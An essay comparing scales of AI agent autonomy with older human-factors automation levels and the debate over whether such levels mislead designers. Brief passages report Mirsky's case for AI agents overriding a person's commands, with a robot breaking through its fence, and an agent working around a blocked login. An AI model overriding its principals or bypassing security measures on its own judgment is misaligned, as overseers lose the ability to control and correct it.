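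The main argument against the fifth level is that developers have less control over what the agent does. Up to level 4, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with third parties. An agent that writes its own code could open a security hole that nobody foresaw, or override human controls. Mitchell and colleagues found no clear benefit from full autonomy that would outweigh these risks, and they think semi-autonomous agents offer a better balance of benefits and risks. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error only by checking other warning systems.

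They acknowledge the argument that fully autonomous systems could help researchers understand human intelligence, make up for human error or, as AGI, help solve problems such as climate change and hunger. They reply that if anyone builds AGI, humans should keep some control over it. This is a reasonable answer to the last point, since an AGI could presumably help with climate research under human supervision.

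A more serious problem is that the scale treats any agent that writes and runs new code as fully autonomous. Coding agents do this all the time. By that standard, Claude Code is fully autonomous even in manual mode, when a programmer approves each command. Elsewhere in the paper, Mitchell and colleagues use a narrower definition, under which a fully autonomous agent writes and executes code "beyond predefined constraints". That would exclude an agent that runs its code inside a sandbox, but then the danger depends on the constraints as well as on who writes the code. They warn that an agent connected to a bank account could drain it, but a level 4 agent could do that with a payment function its developer wrote. An agent that writes code in a sealed sandbox could do much less damage.

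In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) also oppose full autonomy but define it differently. They use a three-level scale that Zeigler published in 1990. A system at level 1 achieves the objectives people set for it, one at level 2 can also adapt to changes in its environment, and one at level 3 can develop its own objectives. They call an AI fully autonomous if it is at level 3 and has no responsible human oversight. By this definition, a coding agent that writes thousands of lines to fix a bug isn't fully autonomous, because its user chose the objective. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would record the ability to set new goals under goal complexity, separately from autonomy.

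Adewumi and colleagues worry that an AI could replace its assigned goal with a harmful one, but they also say that level 2 autonomous weapons would be enough to pose an existential threat without responsible oversight. In that case the danger comes from the lack of oversight, which a grade based on the user's role would show but the level number doesn't.

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that more human control isn't always safer. Trainers teach guide dogs to refuse a command to step in front of a car, and she thinks AI teammates should be able to do something similar. The agent would work out what the person is trying to do and check it against standing goals such as keeping them safe. If the two conflict, it would suggest an alternative or ask for clarification, and override the person only if necessary. Mirsky's own scale is also based on the driving levels,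 and she argues that the right kind of disobedience depends on the level. A grammar checker might correct text unasked but let the user reject the change. A warehouse robot with full autonomy under constraints might break through its fence to move explosives away from a fire.

Mirsky's examples are convincing for single commands where the agent knows about an immediate danger that the person has missed. They show that a person's ability to overrule an agent can cause harm, which makes the case for keeping people in control less one-sided. But they depend on the agent being right about the danger, and they don't show that agents should run unsupervised. Neither side has measured how often agents or people make the worse decision. Mitchell and colleagues base their claim that risk increases with autonomy on their reading of the literature and marketing, not on accident rates.

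### Grading the task

None of these scales tells a developer how much human involvement a particular job needs. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, proposed the Human Agency Scale for this purpose, and surveyed workers to see where their tasks fall on it. A higher grade on this scale means more human involvement:

- H1: the agent handles the task entirely on its own.
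- H2: the agent needs minimal human input to perform at its best.
- H3: the agent and the person are equal partners, and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: the agent needs human input to complete the task successfully.
- H5: the agent can't function without continuous human involvement.

Shao and colleagues recommend automation for tasks at H1 and H2, and agents that assist a person for tasks at H3 to H5. They don't treat higher grades as better. A developer could grade a task first and then choose a suitable agent, but the grades aren't simply the user roles in reverse. H3 corresponds to the L2 collaborator, for example, and no grade clearly corresponds to the L3 consultant.

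For the survey, the Stanford team took tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and kept those that people do on a computer at least once a month. Between January and May 2025 they recruited workers through LinkedIn and the online platforms Prolific and Upwork. After they dropped occupations with fewer than ten participants, they had ratings from 1,500 workers on 844 tasks in 104 occupations.

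Each worker first gave a short spoken interview about their job and their views on AI, and rated only tasks from their occupation that they said they knew. For each task, they considered how much they enjoyed it and whether they worried about losing their job, then rated from 1 to 5 how much they would want an AI to do it completely. For the Human Agency Scale, they considered factors such as the expertise and personal contact involved, then rated how much collaboration the task would need if an AI helped. Separately, 52 AI experts rated what current systems could do, with at least two experts per task.

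Workers were fairly open to automation. Their average rating was above the midpoint for 46.1% of tasks, and the most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, that share was only 17.1%. On the Human Agency Scale, H3 was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Workers and experts gave the same grade to only 26.9% of tasks. Workers chose more human involvement than the experts for 47.5% of tasks and less for about a quarter. The experts put most tasks at H1 in 16 occupations, including computer programmers and travel agents. Editors were the only occupation in which workers mostly chose H5.

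The grades are less precise than these figures suggest. The experts' ratings on the Human Agency Scale had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.511, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Some of the gap between workers and experts could therefore come from disagreement among the experts.

The survey's wording is a bigger issue. Workers rated how much collaboration a task would need "to complete this task effectively", but Shao and colleagues report the answers as the level of human agency that workers want. The two can differ, since someone might be glad to give up a tedious report and still say that it needs considerable collaboration because they don't trust an AI to get the numbers right. Distrust was the most common concern among the 28% of workers who expressed negative feelings about AI in the interviews, ahead of fear of losing their jobs.

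Workers' preferences can still show where people would resist an agent and where they would welcome one that nobody has built. Usage data can miss this unmet demand. The ten occupations that most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of use of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, in an earlier dataset. But preferences can't show which arrangement produces the best work or which is safe. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that workers may not know what agents can do, and that some may not have answered candidly for fear of losing their jobs or being watched. They also expect the results to change as AI improves, and the experts' ratings in particular describe the systems of early 2025.

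### Comparing the scales

The consultancy Gartner published its own four-level scale in May 2026, according to IT-Online: observe, advise, act with approval, and act autonomously. An agent at the lowest level, "observe", can only read data and report to the person who asked. In the scheme of Feng and colleagues, "observer" is the highest level and describes the user. A manager who approved an "observer-level" agent could therefore get a document summariser or an agent that nobody can steer, depending on which scale was meant.

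Gartner's scale also combines agency and autonomy, which Feng and colleagues treat separately. Its two lowest levels restrict agency by limiting the agent to read-only access, while the step from the third level to the fourth increases autonomy by removing a person's approval. An agent that searches files overnight without supervision has no obvious place on the scale.

A coding agent that asks before every edit and command would be at the third of Gartner's four levels, but at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale because it writes and runs code. A grade is therefore of little use unless the reader knows which scale it came from, who assigned it and what the top level means.

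| Scale | What it grades | Who assigns the grade | What the top level means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | The developer, by design; a third party could certify it | The user can only read logs and shut the agent off |
| Morris and colleagues | The AI's role | Designers and users, within what the AI's capability allows | The AI works alone but knows when to consult people |
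| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Independence, alongside efficacy, goal complexity and generality | An outside assessor | The agent does every task without oversight or control |
| Mitchell and colleagues | How much the model controls the program's flow | Anyone who can inspect the code | The model writes and runs new code |
| Adewumi and colleagues | What the system can do with its objectives | They name no assessor | The system develops its own objectives |
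| Shao and colleagues | The human involvement a task needs | Workers and AI experts, by survey | The agent can't function without continuous human involvement |
| Gartner, as reported by IT-Online | The agent's access and its need for approval | The organisation using the agent | The agent acts alone within set limits, and people review exceptions and logs |

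## What the five roles inherit from older automation scales

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, began grading the division of work between a person and a computer in 1978. They started with undersea robots and later covered cockpits, mobile robots and cars. Most of Feng and colleagues' scale has a counterpart in this older work, which also includes at least one arrangement that the five roles leave out.

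### Ten ways to share a decision

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) deals with vehicles and mechanical arms that a person controls from a distance. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody could yet build a robot that would handle varied undersea jobs alone. Sheridan's group at MIT favoured a compromise called supervisory control, in which a computer on the vehicle acts by itself for short periods under restricted conditions while a person watches and occasionally steps in.

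In one of the group's systems, an operator could teach a mechanical arm to take a nut off a bolt and save the routine under a single button. The arm turned the nut and pulled on it, repeating this until it met no resistance, then put the nut in a box and returned control to the operator. The operator could also take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick. Because the stick and the arm could be in different positions, the designers added a separate takeover state to resolve the mismatch. L2 has a similar unsolved handover problem.

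Sheridan and Verplank described the possible arrangements as ten rungs:

1. The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person needn't follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not do it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
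6. The computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and always tells the person what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked.
9. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if it decides the person should know.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the person afterwards.

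Later writers often use the revised list that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) set out in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. In that version, the computer gives no help at level 1, allows the person a restricted time to veto at level 6, and ignores the person at level 10. Parasuraman and colleagues also wanted designers to choose a level separately for gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, so one system could have a different level for each.

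L5 alone covers rungs 7 to 10 of the ten-rung scale, which differ mainly in what the person finds out. The L5 user can read activity logs, which is closest to rung 8. But if an agent writes its own summary and chooses what to include, the user is closer to rung 9, and the agent would still be labeled L5.

### Consent and exception in the cockpit

Charles Billings had worked with pilots, airlines and air traffic controllers for 35 years when he described the pilot's possible roles for NASA in 1991. His range starts with direct manual control. Next comes assisted control, in which displays and other aids help the pilot fly. In shared control, computers reshape the pilot's inputs. The Airbus A320, for example, won't normally let a pilot exceed certain angles of bank or pitch. After that the pilot becomes a manager, in one of three ways:

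- Management by delegation. The pilot tells the autopilot to hold a heading, altitude or speed, or to follow a navigation path, and it carries out those orders.
- Management by consent. The automation has a goal and works towards it alone, but needs the pilot's agreement before each new phase of flight or before certain critical procedures. The A320 could follow a programmed route, but it wouldn't begin its descent from cruising altitude until the pilot acted. Billings knew of no earlier case in an aircraft.
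- Management by exception. The automation does everything the flight needs unless the pilot objects. Flight management systems could already fly a whole programmed route this way, and pilots often had to step in when air traffic control changed the route.

Autonomous operation is at the far end and needs no attention from the pilot. Yaw dampers, which counter a jet's tendency to swing from side to side, are an example.

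Billings liked management by consent because it kept pilots aware of what the aircraft was about to do and gave them a chance to stop it. He said the consent had to be informed, and that researchers still needed to learn how to keep it from becoming perfunctory. Feng and colleagues raised the same worry about L4 users 34 years later.

He also reported a useful rule for deciding which actions should need consent. Douglas Aircraft designed its MD-11 to handle many equipment faults without waiting for the crew, but it didn't fully automate any step that would irreversibly affect the aircraft's ability to complete its mission. Aircraft designers can apply this rule in advance because they know which systems a crew can restore. It is harder to apply to an agent with a web browser, which may come across buttons its developer has never seen.

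An airliner can operate at several levels on Billings's range. A pilot can control thrust by hand while the autopilot steers, and can drop to a lower level when reprogramming the flight computer would take too long.

### Separate axes, roles and functions

In 1989 Victor Riley put autonomy and intelligence on separate axes of a grid. Autonomy was the machine's authority to act, with levels named after roles such as advisor, assistant, partner and supervisor. Intelligence was what the machine could take into account, from raw data up to predictions of the operator's behaviour. A designer could therefore give a machine a lot of authority and little understanding, or the reverse.

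Riley's grid is a precursor to the argument that developers can set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, although Riley's intelligence isn't the same as success on a benchmark. The L3 role is demanding because the agent must work out what to ask its user, which places it far along the grid's intelligence axis. An agent whose user is an approver can ask for a yes or no with much less understanding of that person.

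Jean Scholtz approached the question from the human side in the early 2000s. She listed five roles that people can have around a robot:

- The supervisor watches the overall situation and can change the robot's goals.
- The operator adjusts or steers the robot when its behaviour isn't acceptable.
- The mechanic repairs or changes its hardware.
- The peer works alongside it and can give it commands within the supervisor's goals.
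- The bystander has no authority over the robot but still affects it, for example by stepping into its path.

Like Feng and colleagues, Scholtz named roles for people, but her roles aren't ordered levels, and several people can have different roles around the same robot at once. The five user roles cover only the person who made the request, so they leave out bystanders, such as a colleague whose files the agent changes or a stranger who receives its emails. Bystanders often can't stop the agent, and its autonomy level gives no information about them.

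Mica Endsley and David Kaber split the work itself into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Their scale, in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), has ten levels, each of which assigns these four functions to the person, the computer or both:

| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
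| 1, manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2, action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3, batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4, shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5, decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6, blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7, rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
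| 8, automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9, supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10, full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Endsley and Kaber tested the levels on 30 people doing a simulated control task in which the automation sometimes failed. While the automation worked, people performed best when the computer handled implementation, but those who had given up implementation were worse at recovering when the automation failed.

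Another result raises a concern about L2, where the agent and user draft a plan together. When the person and the computer shared the work in a similar way by generating options together, performance was worse than when either generated them alone. But the experiment used a fast-moving task on a screen, and a person editing a research plan has time to think, so the result justifies testing joint planning rather than abandoning it.

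### Design intent and operating conditions

The engineering body SAE International defines the driving levels in its standard J3016. At level 0 the driver does all the driving. A level 1 system either steers or controls speed, and a level 2 system does both while the driver watches the road. A level 3 system does all the driving under certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when alerted. A level 4 system also works only under certain conditions, but can bring the car to a safe stop without anyone's help. A level 5 system can drive wherever a human driver could.

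A driving system's level depends on what the manufacturer designed it to do. A level 4 system tested on public roads with a safety driver is still level 4, because the driver isn't part of the finished design. Likewise, a driver who stops watching the road doesn't turn a level 2 car into a level 3 car. Feng and colleagues' definition of autonomy also depends on design.

J3016 also requires the manufacturer to state the conditions the system is designed for, such as types of road, weather and speeds, which engineers call the operational design domain. A level 4 car might drive itself only in one city in dry weather, so its level is of little use to a passenger who doesn't know the conditions. The five user roles don't specify such conditions. Feng and colleagues keep the environment fixed in their running example and include it in the certificate they propose. A label that read only "L4" would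 not show whether the developer built the agent for a test folder or a company's live database.

The standard also covers what happens when the system reaches its limits, which at level 4 means stopping safely. The L5 agent in Feng and colleagues' account instead keeps trying until it solves the problem or finds a way around it. That persistence is useful in a simulation, but elsewhere an agent that works around a blocked login may be bypassing a security measure.

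### The five roles beside the older rungs

None of the older scales matches the five roles exactly. The closest counterparts are as follows.

| Role | Sheridan and Verplank | Billings | Endsley and Kaber | Scholtz | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | Rungs 1 to 5 | Assisted control | Batch processing; decision support | Operator | Level 1 |
| L2, collaborator | No close match | Shared control; delegation | Shared control | Peer | No close match |
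| L3, consultant | No close match | Delegation | Automated decision making | Supervisor | No close match |
| L4, approver | Rung 5 for some actions, rungs 7 and 8 for the rest | Consent for some actions, autonomous operation for the rest | Blended decision making; supervisory control | Supervisor, with less control | Level 3, for requests for help |
| L5, observer | Rung 8, plus an off-switch | Autonomous operation | Full automation, plus an off-switch | Bystander, with an off-switch | Levels 4 and 5 |

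Riley's grid has no column because one of his machine roles can go with several user roles. A machine "partner", for example, might work beside a collaborator or lead a consultant.

Sheridan and Verplank's levels fit the lowest and highest roles best, because they describe how a person and a computer make a single decision, while L2 and L3 describe how the two work through a long job together. Two other terms from Sheridan's group suit L2 better. A person and a computer *share* control when they work on the same task at the same time, and *trade* control when one hands a task over to the other completely. In the L2 version of the running example, the user and the agent share control of the report and trade control of parts of it.

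The L1 row covers five rungs because an L1 agent does several kinds of work. When the user clicks a button to get a report summarised, the user has decided what to do and the agent carries it out, as on rung 1. When the agent suggests search queries, it is on rung 2 or 3. When it offers to do something and waits for approval, it is on rung 5.

### How the approver mixes consent with free action

The L4 agent in Feng and colleagues' example deals with its user in four different ways while it writes one report:

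- The user asked in advance to approve anything that involves a login screen, so the agent stops there. This is rung 5, or management by consent.
- The agent asks whether an informal, bullet-pointed report is acceptable. This is also consent, but the agent itself judged that the format needed approval.
- The agent picks a dataset, downloads it and analyses it without asking. This is rung 7 if it always reports the choice, and rung 8 if the user has to look it up.
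- The agent asks for an API key because it can't use an analysis tool without one. No rung covers this, since Sheridan and Verplank's computer never needs anything from the person except a decision. The nearest precedent is the SAE level 3 car, which asks a person to take over. But the L4 user only supplies the key, and the agent carries on.

The approver role combines consent for some actions with free action by the agent elsewhere. The free part isn't quite management by exception, because Billings's pilot can change the aircraft's goals at any time, while the L4 user can see the agent's plan but has no stated way to object to it. The only controls Feng and colleagues require at L4 are approval requests and a way to set the conditions for them. They require an off-switch only at L5, although they presumably expect agents at lower levels to have one too.

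Because the user and the agent both help decide which actions need approval, L4 covers a wide range of agents. One L4 agent might ask before nearly every action and spend most of its time on rung 5, while another might ask only before payments and spend most of its time on rung 7 or 8. Their users would have very different jobs. Billings's consent points vary less because every pilot knows the standard phases of a flight, such as the descent after the cruise. A research report has no phases that everyone would recognise, so the list of actions that need approval matters more than the L4 label.

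### The missing veto

None of the five roles works like rung 6, where the computer announces what it is about to do and goes ahead unless the person stops it in time.

Suppose an agent drafts an email to a customer and tells the user it will send it in ten minutes unless they cancel. This agent fits neither L4, where the agent waits for approval before a consequential action, nor L5, where the user can't influence individual actions. An L4 user can choose when the agent asks for approval, but this choice doesn't cover what the agent does if the user never answers.

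An L2 user can take over at any time, an L3 user can pause the agent at a particular step, and an L5 user can shut everything down, but none of these roles requires the agent to announce an action and then wait. The L4 agent shows its plan before it starts, but its user has no way to stop it.

The difference between approval and a veto matters most when the user isn't paying attention. If the user is at lunch, an agent that needs approval holds the email, while an agent with a veto period sends it. A veto keeps work moving and spares the user from answering every request, but the agent can't tell whether silence means agreement or absence. The 1978 wording of rung 6 guards against this by giving the person "plenty of time" to act. The revised wording gives only "restricted time", which could be a few seconds.

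An agent that takes hundreds of steps would make little progress if it paused for ten minutes before each one, so a long veto period suits only rare, slow actions such as a scheduled email or a software release. That is a fair reason to treat the veto period as a setting rather than a sixth role. But anyone who describes an agent by its level would also need to state what the agent does when its user doesn't reply.

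### What is inherited

Feng and colleagues cite none of these older scales (Sheridan and Verplank, Billings, Riley, Scholtz, Endsley and Kaber, and J3016) among their 44 references. They credit Morris and colleagues with the idea of looking at autonomy from the human side, and they take the meaning of the word from robotics, citing George Bekey's 2005 textbook and Kim, Anthis and Sebo's *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*. The resemblances therefore don't prove direct borrowing. Some of the older ideas may have reached Feng and colleagues through other work, and designers who face the same problem could also arrive at similar answers independently.

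The five roles most clearly resemble older scales in forming a single ordered line, from the person doing the work to the machine doing it. Sheridan and Verplank, Billings and SAE all use such a line. Riley instead used two axes. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, also uses two, so a system can have both high automation and high human control. Kim and colleagues complain that people who study robots rarely treat autonomy as more than one dimension, and they propose six forms of it. Feng and colleagues cite them only for a definition that measures how long a robot can work without an operator. Feng and colleagues do treat agency as a separate property, but they still place autonomy on one line.

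Robotics researchers have also used a scale that runs from direct remote control to peer-to-peer collaboration. Collaboration is the hardest to achieve on that scale because the robot has to work alone at times and also know when and how to involve its partner. On the five-level scale, collaboration is the second-lowest level of autonomy. Both orders make sense, since the robotics scale is based on how well the human and robot can interact, while the five levels are based on how little the user has to do.

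The five roles also follow SAE in having the designer fix the user's role. Billings and Sheridan's group left more of that choice to the person at the controls. A pilot could turn off the autopilot, and the undersea operator could take manual control. An L4 user can lengthen the list of actions that need approval, but can't turn the agent into an L2 partner if its developer didn't build in a way to take over. A fixed role makes an agent easier to label, but the user may not be able to take back control when a task is harder than expected.

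### What is new

The consultant role goes furthest beyond the older scales, although it has a partial precursor. At level 8 of Endsley and Kaber's scale, the computer chooses among its own options and the person's suggestions, then carries out its choice. The person advises and the machine decides, much as at L3. But the older schemes generally took the goal as settled. The pilot knew the destination, and the undersea operator wanted the nut in the box. In the L3 example, the user changes the task after seeing the agent's first plan, asking for research questions before any data analysis. The agent has to ask open questions because the user's preferences take shape during the work.

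The older scales also assumed that the user was a person. Their designers did consider machines that monitor people, and Billings wanted pilots and cockpit automation to monitor each other, but a person was always in command. If the user is another agent, the five roles still describe who plans and who asks whom, but much of the evidence behind the older scales no longer applies. Endsley and Kaber measured people's workload and situation awareness, and results about tired or distracted operators are not evidence of how one program should supervise another.

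Skill-building is a partly new reason to choose a low level of autonomy. Aviation already had a reason to protect pilots' skills, because the automation might fail. To qualify on an aircraft, pilots have to show that they can fly it without automatic help, if regulators have certified it to be flown that way. Billings also wanted to keep long-haul crews involved in the flight, but warned that pilots would resent, and find ways around, tasks that existed only to prove they were still there. In all of these cases the skill matters because the flight may depend on it, whereas the language learner in Feng and colleagues' example wants to speak the language, and would lose out by relying on the agent even if its translation were perfect.

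## The objection that levels mislead designers, and the replies

Human-factors researchers have argued for decades about whether ordered scales like the five user roles help designers or mislead them. Critics think a designer who starts from a list of levels will focus on how much the machine should do and neglect how the person and the machine will work together. Defenders reply that levels help predict how well people cope when automation fails, which is worth knowing even if the predictions are rough. Feng and colleagues' scale avoids part of the criticism because it grades the user's role, but the rest applies to it as much as to the older scales.

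### The mistake of thinking that machines replace work

In 1951 Paul Fitts and his colleagues compared what people and machines each do well, so that designers could give every task to the better performer. Later writers called this comparison the MABA-MABA list, short for "Men Are Better At, Machines Are Better At", according to *The ironies of human factors* (2025).

Dividing a job by listing which tasks go to people and which go to machines assumes that the tasks stay the same whoever does them. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argued that this method can't work, because automation changes what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They wanted designers to ask how people and machines can get along instead of refining those lists.

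Suppose a coding agent takes over writing tests. The programmer then has new tasks that weren't on the list the designer divided up. She has to describe what the tests should check, read tests she didn't write, and judge whether a passing test proves anything.

The critics had a precedent from industry in *Ironies of Automation*, where Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Operators usually stayed responsible for abnormal conditions, the hardest part of the job, but lost the routine work that would have been good practice for handling them.

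In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues contrast what designers expect from automation with what people experience. Designers expect it to free up attention, but people often end up with more activities to track. They also expect people to need less knowledge, when people actually need new knowledge and may lack the context to make decisions. The paper also cites the "law of stretched systems", which holds that people use any improvement to do more, or to do it faster. For example, a manager who learns that an agent can draft a report in an hour may ask for five reports a day, leaving the analyst less time to check each one.

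### A task force that wanted to drop levels

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) advised the US Department of Defense to abandon levels of autonomy. The board is a committee that gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice. The task force behind the report had studied drones and other unmanned vehicles, and had seen the armed services spend time and money on competing definitions. Some services had turned the levels into roadmaps, with milestones set by the functions a computer would need to reach the next level.

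The task force's two main objections were that the levels drew attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the people operating it, and that a system can be at several levels at once. A drone might fly between waypoints by itself while one person points its camera and another approves each change of target. This arrangement also changes between take-off, the main part of the mission and landing, so a single level for the whole drone hides how the work is divided.

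According to the task force, the roadmaps led to brittle designs that worked as planned but needed extra staff whenever something unforeseen happened. In one case it described, planners expected to keep 20 drone patrols in the air but then faced demand for 85, around the clock. A single combat air patrol commonly needed 170 people to support it. The case shows that planners can badly underestimate the human work behind an unmanned vehicle, but it doesn't show that levels caused the error. The growth in demand would have strained the system however its designers had described it.

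The task force blamed later readers more than Sheridan, whose scale it regarded as a vocabulary for describing who is doing what at a given moment. It offered three views in place of levels:

- who uses the automation, from the operator of one vehicle to the commander of the mission
- how the division of work changes over the course of a mission
- what each gain in autonomy costs elsewhere; for example, a system that follows its plan efficiently may fail to notice that the plan no longer fits

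### Two kinds of autonomy, and the need to work together

Bradshaw and his co-authors agreed with the task force and added another reason. They think "autonomy" covers two properties. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to take care of itself, and self-directedness is its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers were more self-sufficient than self-directed. NASA didn't fully trust their abilities, because the consequences of a mistake would have been so serious, and had a sizeable team of engineers manage them closely. Bradshaw and his co-authors call this under-reliance. They call the opposite over-trust, when people give a machine more freedom than its abilities justify.

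They list seven problems with levels. Several repeat the task force's objections, but two go further. Levels can't always be clearly ranked, because a machine can be high in self-directedness and low in self-sufficiency in the same situation. A machine's autonomy also depends on its setting. A thermostat can control a house's temperature without help or supervision, but it would fail as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica.

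Bradshaw and colleagues also argue that levels only describe how to divide the work, when the harder problem is designing for interdependence. One of them, Matthew Johnson, had already worked on coactive design, an approach that starts from this problem. The designer asks what the person and the machine each need from the other to do their part. People need to be able to observe a machine, understand it and predict what it will do next, and the machine needs to respond when they direct it. Bradshaw and colleagues warn about "strong silent automation", which may be very competent but doesn't show what it is doing or when it will finish.

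They think it no longer makes sense to talk of handing a task over in the closest kinds of collaboration. If a programmer changes one function while an agent changes another that depends on it, each has to see the other's edits as they happen. Two coding agents could both be labeled "collaborator" even though only one made these live edits visible to both sides.

These critics aren't independent of one another, because David Woods co-wrote the 2002 and 2013 papers and the task force cites his work. They rely on argument and field experience. None compared design teams that used levels with teams that didn't, so the claim that levels lead to worse designs is plausible but untested.

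### What happens when the automation fails

The defenders' best evidence comes from experiments in which automation works for a while and then stops. In an early one from 1995, Endsley and Kiris compared five arrangements: manual work, decision support, an AI that acted by consent, an AI that the person monitored, and full automation. After the automation stopped, people who had been working under full automation did worst. MITRE, a US research organisation, reproduces the results in a paper on automation in aviation.

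Researchers usually explain this by a loss of situation awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. People who choose each action have to keep up with the situation, but they can lose track of it when they watch a machine choose instead.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Within each experiment, they ranked the arrangements from least to most automated, ranked people's results, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. They then averaged these figures. On their measure, 1 means that people's scores always rose with more automation, −1 that they always fell, and 0 that there was no consistent pattern.

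| What the researchers measured | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation was therefore associated with better performance in routine operation and worse performance when the automation failed. The researchers called this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The workload result is the weakest of the four, because two experiments found strong effects in the opposite direction and the average just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

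They found a much sharper contrast in six experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also helps choose an action. The correlation there was 0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. They concluded that no level gives people the benefits without the costs, and that people should keep some part in choosing actions if they may have to recover from a failure. But only two of the six experiments tested people after the automation failed, and two of the four authors had helped run both. The evidence that the trade-off exists is broader than the evidence for where it becomes severe.

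### Students and licensed operators

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning dispute that these results apply to complex work. They have spent about twenty years studying automation in realistic simulators, including ones of nuclear control rooms. They point out that only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone other than students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise.

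The trade-off doesn't show up in those four experiments. Performance while the automation worked had a perfect positive correlation with the degree of automation in one experiment, a strongly negative one (−0.82) in another, and none in the other two. Three of the four measured situation awareness, and none found that it changed with the degree of automation.

Jamieson and Skraaning added an early result from their own study, in which licensed nuclear operators worked through complex scenarios in a full-scale simulator with four levels of procedure automation. More automation had no consistent effect on the operators' performance or workload, but it had a large positive effect on their situation awareness, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

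This is a good reason not to assume that experts lose track of an automated system as quickly as students with a few hours' training. But it provides little evidence on the most important half of the trade-off, which is how well people do their main task by hand after the automation fails. Of the five experiments that Jamieson and Skraaning tabulated, only one, with air traffic controllers, measured this, and it found no effect of the degree of automation. Their own nuclear result has no entry for that measure.

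The ranking method can also easily miss real differences. It treats two arrangements as tied whenever the difference between them isn't statistically significant, and researchers can rarely recruit enough pilots or controllers to detect a modest difference. Jamieson and Skraaning have doubts about the method themselves. They later ran another study with professionals in a realistic setting, which they consider a proper test of the trade-off, and the argument has continued since.

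### The case for keeping levels

In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* ran a special issue on these questions. EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that it opened with an article by David Kaber, Endsley's co-author on the 1999 scale. Kaber accepted much of the criticism. Jamieson and Skraaning write that he granted that individual experiments gave inconsistent results, and that levels matter little to design if nobody can connect them to how people perform.

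Kaber's solution was to improve the levels. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (Kaber, 2019), which summarizes the earlier article, called for detailed descriptions of how people respond at each level and gave the SAE driving levels as an example of a scale that researchers could specify further. Jamieson and Skraaning report two other arguments from Kaber, that levels are convenient and that designers should hesitate to give up the best tool human-factors research offers when there is nothing to replace it. *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (Wickens, 2017) also defended the approach, arguing that researchers could meet some of Kaber's concerns by simplifying the trade-off model in some ways and elaborating it in others.

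Jamieson and Skraaning replied that a model with poor predictions isn't handy, and that researchers can reject a theory before they have a better one. They doubt that anyone will ever collect enough data on human performance to make finer levels work. They also found that people in several industries had tried levels and given them up:

- Several airlines began with policies that ranked cockpit automation in a simple hierarchy. They found that pilots select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently, in combinations that fit no single order. The airlines then let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation.
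- An engineering group working on automated oil drilling had discussed levels over five or six meetings. At a workshop in 2014, one of its members asked whether anyone was finding the idea useful, and nobody said yes.

The SAE driving levels are a counterexample, because industry and regulators did adopt them. Jamieson and Skraaning respond that SAE kept its scale simple by leaving out features such as automatic emergency braking, even though they take control of the car. Research on how people behave in automated cars hasn't settled the matter either. Vasta and Biondi (2025) report in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* that some earlier studies found partial automation led to a poor level of workload, while others found little difference from manual driving.

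Part of the disagreement is about what levels are for. Jamieson and Skraaning show that a level is a weak guide to how well a trained crew will perform, which matters to someone designing a control room. A buyer who wants to know whether an agent will ask before it spends money needs an accurate description, which doesn't have to predict performance. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that levels offer an intuitive description, and that the 2014 results support using them to predict performance on simple work.

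### Criticisms that the user roles answer

The task force complained that levels drew attention to the computer. Feng and colleagues instead ask what the user does, and discuss how the user and agent should communicate at every level. The questions they leave open concern collaboration, such as when an agent should consult its user or how it should hand over a task. These questions are much closer to what the task force and Bradshaw's group wanted designers to think about than the functions on a military roadmap were.

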